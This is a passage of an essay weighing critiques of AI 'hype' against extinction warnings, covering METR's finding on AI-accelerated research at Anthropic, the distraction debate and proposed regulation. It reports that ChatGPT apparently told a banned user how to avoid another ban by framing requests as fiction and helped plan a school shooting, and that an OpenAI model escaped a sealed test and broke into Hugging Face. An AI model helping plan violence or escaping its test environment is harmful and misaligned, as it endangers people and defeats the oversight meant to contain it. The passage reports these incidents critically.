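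In *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News summarized METR's finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had made a narrower claim, about well-specified tasks, and was unsure how far it applied to messier work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR's team was not unanimous and did not try the unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, with good reason. In a trial it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

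So Jones was wrong to say there was no evidence. AI is very probably helping Anthropic build better AI faster. A more defensible claim would have been that nobody had shown AI improving itself without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life" to METR. A doubling of progress with humans doing much of the work is still far from the runaway process in the extinction scenarios.

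A sceptic may also doubt the number because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers can't check this assessment themselves, as they can the Riemann proof, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. They can at least compare it with work on public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated such models for METR and found that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

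Anthropic's own account of its progress doesn't fit the sales-pitch theory very well. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate only just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had a reason to round down, since crossing its own threshold would invite awkward questions, whereas a company trying to frighten people into buying shares would presumably have rounded up.

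### GPT-2

OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Many researchers thought withholding it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

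OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is probably the best example of a warning that failed. The model did write more fluently than earlier ones, as OpenAI claimed, but widespread abuse never followed. In OpenAI's defence, it had said only that misuse was possible, and delaying the full release by nine months did very little harm.

The political scientist David Karpf, who firmly counts himself a sceptic, describes an email he received in September 2026 in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026). The sender introduced itself as an AI agent, discussed an article he had written two years earlier and offered to edit a video clip from his podcast for $20. Karpf thought it might be a scam, with a solid chance of fooling someone more gullible, and he expects a flood of similar messages. OpenAI's worry about automated spam was premature for GPT-2, but it looks much more justified for models seven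 years later.

### What Vinsel and Karpf say now

Vinsel has changed his mind about whether AI works. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk he gave to historians in November and then published in his newsletter, he says that we "KNOW" these tools are useful for historical research. He still thinks the media are full of hype, but he also thinks hype is useful because it leads people to experiment. He says people keep a product only if it helps them, because in the end they "trust their experience more than they trust hype."

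Historians' experience has been mixed. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) reports building archival databases with AI in days instead of months. But when she asked ChatGPT about an antisemitic children's book from 1938, it named the wrong author. It then pointed her to a real entry in Goebbels' diary, told her in a later session that the entry didn't exist, and finally sent her to a neo-Nazi edition without warning her. She caught the mistakes because she already knew the subject. Someone who didn't might have been satisfied with the answers, so experience is a less reliable check on hype than Vinsel suggests.

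Vinsel mainly argues that people are adopting AI in a completely normal, even boring, way. A few enthusiasts show what is possible, and others follow slowly once the benefits are obvious. His title is a homage to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean that the effects will be small. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

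Electricity shows why slow adoption is poor evidence against a technology's abilities. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. By 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The motors worked well, but owners gained little from them until they redesigned their factories.

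The same delay can make a forecast wrong even when its claim about ability is true. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. AI became very good at reading some kinds of scan. But radiologists also do other work, and hospitals are careful about what they trust. America still has a shortage of radiologists. Hinton later conceded that he had spoken too broadly.

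Karpf makes a related distinction when he writes that AI isn't vaporware (a product announced but never delivered) but that the AI future is. He accepts that programmers find AI coding tools useful and calls the change "interesting, but bounded". It is sensible to separate the tools from the promised future, but whether the change is bounded depends on what the programmers are building. If they are building the next AI, as they are at Anthropic, better coding tools may speed up progress in everything else AI does.

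Vinsel's account of adoption has a similar gap. It explains how ordinary people and organisations come to use a tool, and he says he has little interest in Silicon Valley's thinkers. But the danger that AI safety researchers describe doesn't require many users. A single company could lose control of a model it never released, while everyone else was adopting last year's model at an ordinary pace. Vinsel doesn't discuss this possibility in the talk or reply to the researchers who worry about it. He also announces an article for *MIT Technology Review*, but says it will compare how people experience tools they choose with how they experience tools their managers impose.

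### Whether to wait for the technology

*If and Then* (2007), by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, supports Vinsel's preference for studying technology that exists. Nordmann criticized what he called speculative ethics, in which a writer supposes that some technology might become possible and then describes consequences that demand attention now. Along the way the "if" drops out, and readers start treating a possibility as something about to happen. Nordmann thought that people have only so much time for ethical concern and shouldn't spend it on incredible futures while real problems go unexamined.

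Rebecca Roache argued in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that refusing to consider speculative scenarios could leave people unprepared for those that happen. How much attention a scenario deserves also depends on what is at stake. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills a million people is as bad, on average, as the certain death of ten thousand. But this reasoning depends on someone's estimate of the probability. If the imagined disaster is large enough, even an invented estimate will make it look more important than anything happening today.

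The case for starting early is strongest when preparation takes a long time. If a safeguard takes three years to develop and the danger is four years away at the current rate of progress, there is a year to spare. If that rate doubles, the danger arrives in two years and the safeguard is a year late. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, so anyone planning by the old rate may have less time than they think. Vinsel relies on experience to correct hype, but nobody could learn from a disaster that nobody survived.

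In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. Nobody could build one, but the American standards agency NIST asked researchers for replacements in 2016 and published the first new standards in 2024. Those standards took eight years, so if NIST had waited for a working machine, it would have started at least eight years too late.

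But Shor had proved what the machine would do, and people were unsure only about when somebody would build it. AI safety researchers have no such proof that a superintelligence would try to kill everyone, so Nordmann's objection has more force against them. It has less force against research on the models that companies already have, such as tests of whether a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is watching. This research would be worth doing even if superintelligence never came, and if it did come, people would already have some practice.

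## Which harms get played down, and by whom

Many people who call extinction warnings criti-hype think the warnings do damage because, while journalists and politicians discuss the end of the world, AI companies go on hurting people with little interference. AI safety researchers complain that sceptics who laugh at the warnings are leaving everybody exposed to a much greater danger.

### What Marx and Ball say the warnings hide

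Seventeen days after Coxon resigned, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx gave an angry version of the complaint in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026). Marx argues that stories about rogue machines make AI products look more capable than they are, and get politicians who were starting to think about regulation to focus instead on a future that Marx thinks will never come.

Marx's main example is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The shooter killed their mother and brother, and then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter's ChatGPT account because of violent conversations that worried some employees, but its leaders decided not to tell the authorities. The shooter then opened a second account. Marx summarizes reporting by *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT explained how to avoid another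 ban by presenting the scenarios as fiction, and that it helped plan the attack over eight months. Victims, their families and the province are now suing OpenAI.

This is strong evidence that AI is already involved in terrible harm, but weaker evidence that extinction warnings distract people from it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported OpenAI's decision within days of the shooting. The province's lawsuit and the *Mother Jones* report both made the news in late September, when coverage of Coxon and Hubinger was still heavy. Marx could fairly reply that eight deaths deserved more attention than a resignation. But a chatbot was apparently useful to a killer, which fits badly with the idea that chatbots are less capable than they appear.

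In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but would rather have urgent legislation on fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright and political deepfakes. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks claims about existential threats may obscure these dangers, intentionally or not.

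Ball also argues that the warnings shift responsibility away from companies. In one of the summer's incidents, an OpenAI model escaped a test that was meant to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In a longer article the next month, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the whole debate.

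Ball is right that OpenAI was responsible for its own security. But the security lapse explains only how the model got out, and AI safety researchers also want to know why it did. They fear that companies will make the same kind of mistake with a much more capable model, so Mitchell's account of the incident could easily appear in one of their warnings.

### Testing the distraction claim

The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

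One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated the risks. The table gives the average change among people who read the headlines about existential threats.

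| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The two increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second were still significant after the correction. The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, in the first study, slightly more worried about immediate harm too.

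The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only result that supports Marx and Ball. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the third study is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely. People in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

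In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes describes the result cautiously, saying that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the experiments tested only how people felt just after reading five headlines. People can easily worry about two things at once, but front-page space and parliamentary time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

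Evidence about institutions is much thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. It relies partly on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public had not ignored current harms as concern about extinction grew. This counts against the idea that one topic simply replaced the other. But interest in every aspect of AI was growing at the time, so the finding doesn't show whether current harms would have received more or less attention without the extinction warnings.

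*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also said that catastrophe was less likely but that nobody could rule it out. The warning about distraction doesn't show that policymakers had been distracted, and the committee itself considered both dangers.

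Extinction warnings may also be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships or mental health. They say that extinction warnings have not led to sustained public action. If they are right, people who want stricter rules for AI have a practical reason to talk about present harms, even if they mainly fear extinction.

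The opposite accusation, that sceptics are hiding a danger, has been tested less. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher who has helped to run a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, replies that people could care about both. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

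Hoes and Gilardi's results support Price against the editorial, since people who read doomsday warnings mostly kept worrying about present harms. But they didn't show anyone an article that dismissed the warnings as hype, so their results don't show whether such articles make people complacent. And if the warnings are overstated, a sceptic who says so isn't hiding anything.

### Starting with the pain

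In "Start Where the Pain Is" (2024), Vinsel offers a more constructive version of the complaint. According to a summary by the education researcher Neil Selwyn, which NEPC republished, Vinsel asks scholars who say they care about suffering to choose their topics by looking for it. He wants them to begin with people who lack safe housing, clean water, medicine or time to rest, and only then ask how technology is involved, along with other causes.

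Vinsel holds up Julia Ticona's research on people in insecure jobs as a model. She found them in phone shops, petrol stations and convenience stores, and gradually learned how they used their phones to get by. Her participants led her to see that they were harmed by depending on digital technology in a labour market that profits from their insecurity. Researchers often assume instead that poor people suffer because they lack the technology.

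Selwyn applies the idea to schools and universities. During the pandemic, critics wrote a great deal about software that watches students during online exams, although most universities never adopted it. Students spend far more time struggling with ordinary, badly designed university websites, which scholars find less exciting to write about.

Vinsel's advice is just as awkward for people who study AI's present harms. In *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble* (2026), the anthropologist Dawn Nafus counted the sessions at a Seattle meeting of the main scholarly society in Vinsel's field and found that 329 of 1,389, or 24 percent, were clearly about AI. She says many speakers carefully avoided criti-hype, and she doesn't think their work was bad, but she worries about everything else they could have studied. She had no earlier count for comparison, so she can't show which subjects got less attention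 as a result. The talks she describes were about surveillance, automation and mining far more than about extinction.

In an interview with Justin Hendrix in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (2026), the political scientist Jascha Bareis similarly says that even critics of hype use up scarce attention, because they bring the hyped claim back into public view.

Another problem with Vinsel's rule is that a researcher who always started with existing pain would never study how to prevent a new disaster. Few people have replied directly to Vinsel on behalf of those he criticized, but there is an older defence of the kind of work ELSI researchers do. *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) cites the German philosopher Armin Grunwald, who argued in 2010 that public debate about imagined technologies can influence how engineers develop the real ones. Grunwald thought this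 could outweigh the danger of tunnel vision. The American law against genetic discrimination is a reasonable example, since Congress passed it before such discrimination was common.

Zuboff's defenders can also point to her book's results. It made people feel that the power of Google and Facebook was an urgent problem, which may have helped the European Union pass its Digital Services Act in 2022. The Act bans platforms from profiling children to target advertisements at them, which is a sensible rule even if the advertisements work less well than Facebook tells its customers. But this defends the book's effects more than its accuracy. Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Deflating the concept of ‘surveillance capitalism’*, quotes Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow, whose case against the same companies doesn't depend on a belief in mind control. They say Big Tech harms people by using monopoly power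 to limit what they can buy, hide rivals' products and lock them in.

### Critics who want to drop the word hype

Some people on the left also think that calling AI "hype" plays down harm. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer (2025), in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't. They agree that there is plenty of hype, but think that hardly any of the problems would disappear with it. They also criticize the habit of "declaring AI doomerism advertising".

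One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to search social media for speech the government dislikes and to cancel the visas of foreigners who post it. The software surely makes mistakes, but Blix and Glimmer argue that these hardly matter to officials who want to deport many people and frighten the rest into silence, and may even help them, because nobody can tell who will be next. Similarly, they argue that an employer can use AI to hold down pay even if the AI does the job worse than a person, provided it is cheap enough to make the threat of replacement credible. Cheap clothes also took over much of the market, even though they fall apart after a few months.

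This is a good objection to critics who stop once they have shown that a product doesn't work. Proof that a tool makes errors won't persuade an official who doesn't mind them to abandon it. But such proof can help a person fighting deportation in court, and Sharma's example of emotion recognition shows that attacking the science can help win a ban. The argument about wages is mostly a prediction. The steady unemployment figures don't refute it, because pay can fall while people keep their jobs.

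In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Ben Green argue that hype is a problem because it entrenches the AI industry, whether or not it describes AI accurately. They use entrenchment to mean that power and money collect in a few companies, AI spreads quickly through every sector, and the public has little say. They therefore doubt that teaching people how AI works is the right remedy, and they recommend organized opposition.

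Their argument weakens Vinsel's concept, which depends on exaggeration. Vinsel showed that Facebook's effect on its users' moods was tiny, but on this view Facebook's publicity would have been just as harmful if the effect had been large. The argument also preserves part of the concept. Critics who relied on AI being feeble have a weaker case now that a mathematician has used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Chowdhary, Zhang and Green can accept that proof and still object to who benefits. They could object to some warnings in the same way. If people believe Amodei that careful companies must build dangerous AI before authoritarian states do, Anthropic gains influence whether or not he is right.

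If criti-hype meant any criticism that entrenches the industry, an accurate warning could qualify, and readers couldn't tell from the label whether to believe it. Anyone using the label would also have to show that the warning had strengthened the industry. That would be difficult with Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to ban the technology. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green describe hype as presenting AI as "transformative, inevitable, and urgently necessary", and Yudkowsky and Soares agree only that it is transformative.

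### Rules that would help with both

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and others. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge and the break-in at Hugging Face suggest why, since in both cases OpenAI knew or controlled something that outsiders didn't, and its own precautions failed.

An outside auditor could check both whether a test environment is sealed and whether a banned user can open another account. Incident reports can also cover both kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act has a single definition of a serious incident, which includes a person's death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have to report such incidents. A regulator that collects these reports might notice repeated failures in a company's safeguards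 before they become catastrophic.

Those reports come after the harm, though, and in Tumbler Ridge the police needed to hear from OpenAI beforehand. A law could require companies to pass on threatening conversations, but the companies would then have to read more of what people tell their chatbots. Anyone who objects to the government searching immigrants' posts might reasonably object to that too, so measures against one present harm can make another worse.

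Liability is most useful when a harm leaves someone able to sue. If OpenAI has to pay the families in Tumbler Ridge, other companies will have a reason to act on their own employees' concerns, and the same caution might prevent a larger disaster. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and no one would be left to collect after an extinction. People who fear extinction therefore also want rules that apply before anything goes wrong, such as Amodei's waiting period for new models. That rule wouldn't help an artist whose work a company had copied, and a ban on emotion recognition at work wouldn't stop a superintelligence.

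Campaigners for these separate rules do compete for legislators' time, and researchers compete for grants. Marché Arends, a South African journalist whom Hendrix also interviewed, spent a year investigating companies that recruit African workers to do the small tasks used to train language models. A foundation that spent its whole AI budget on tests for runaway models would have none left for an investigation like hers.
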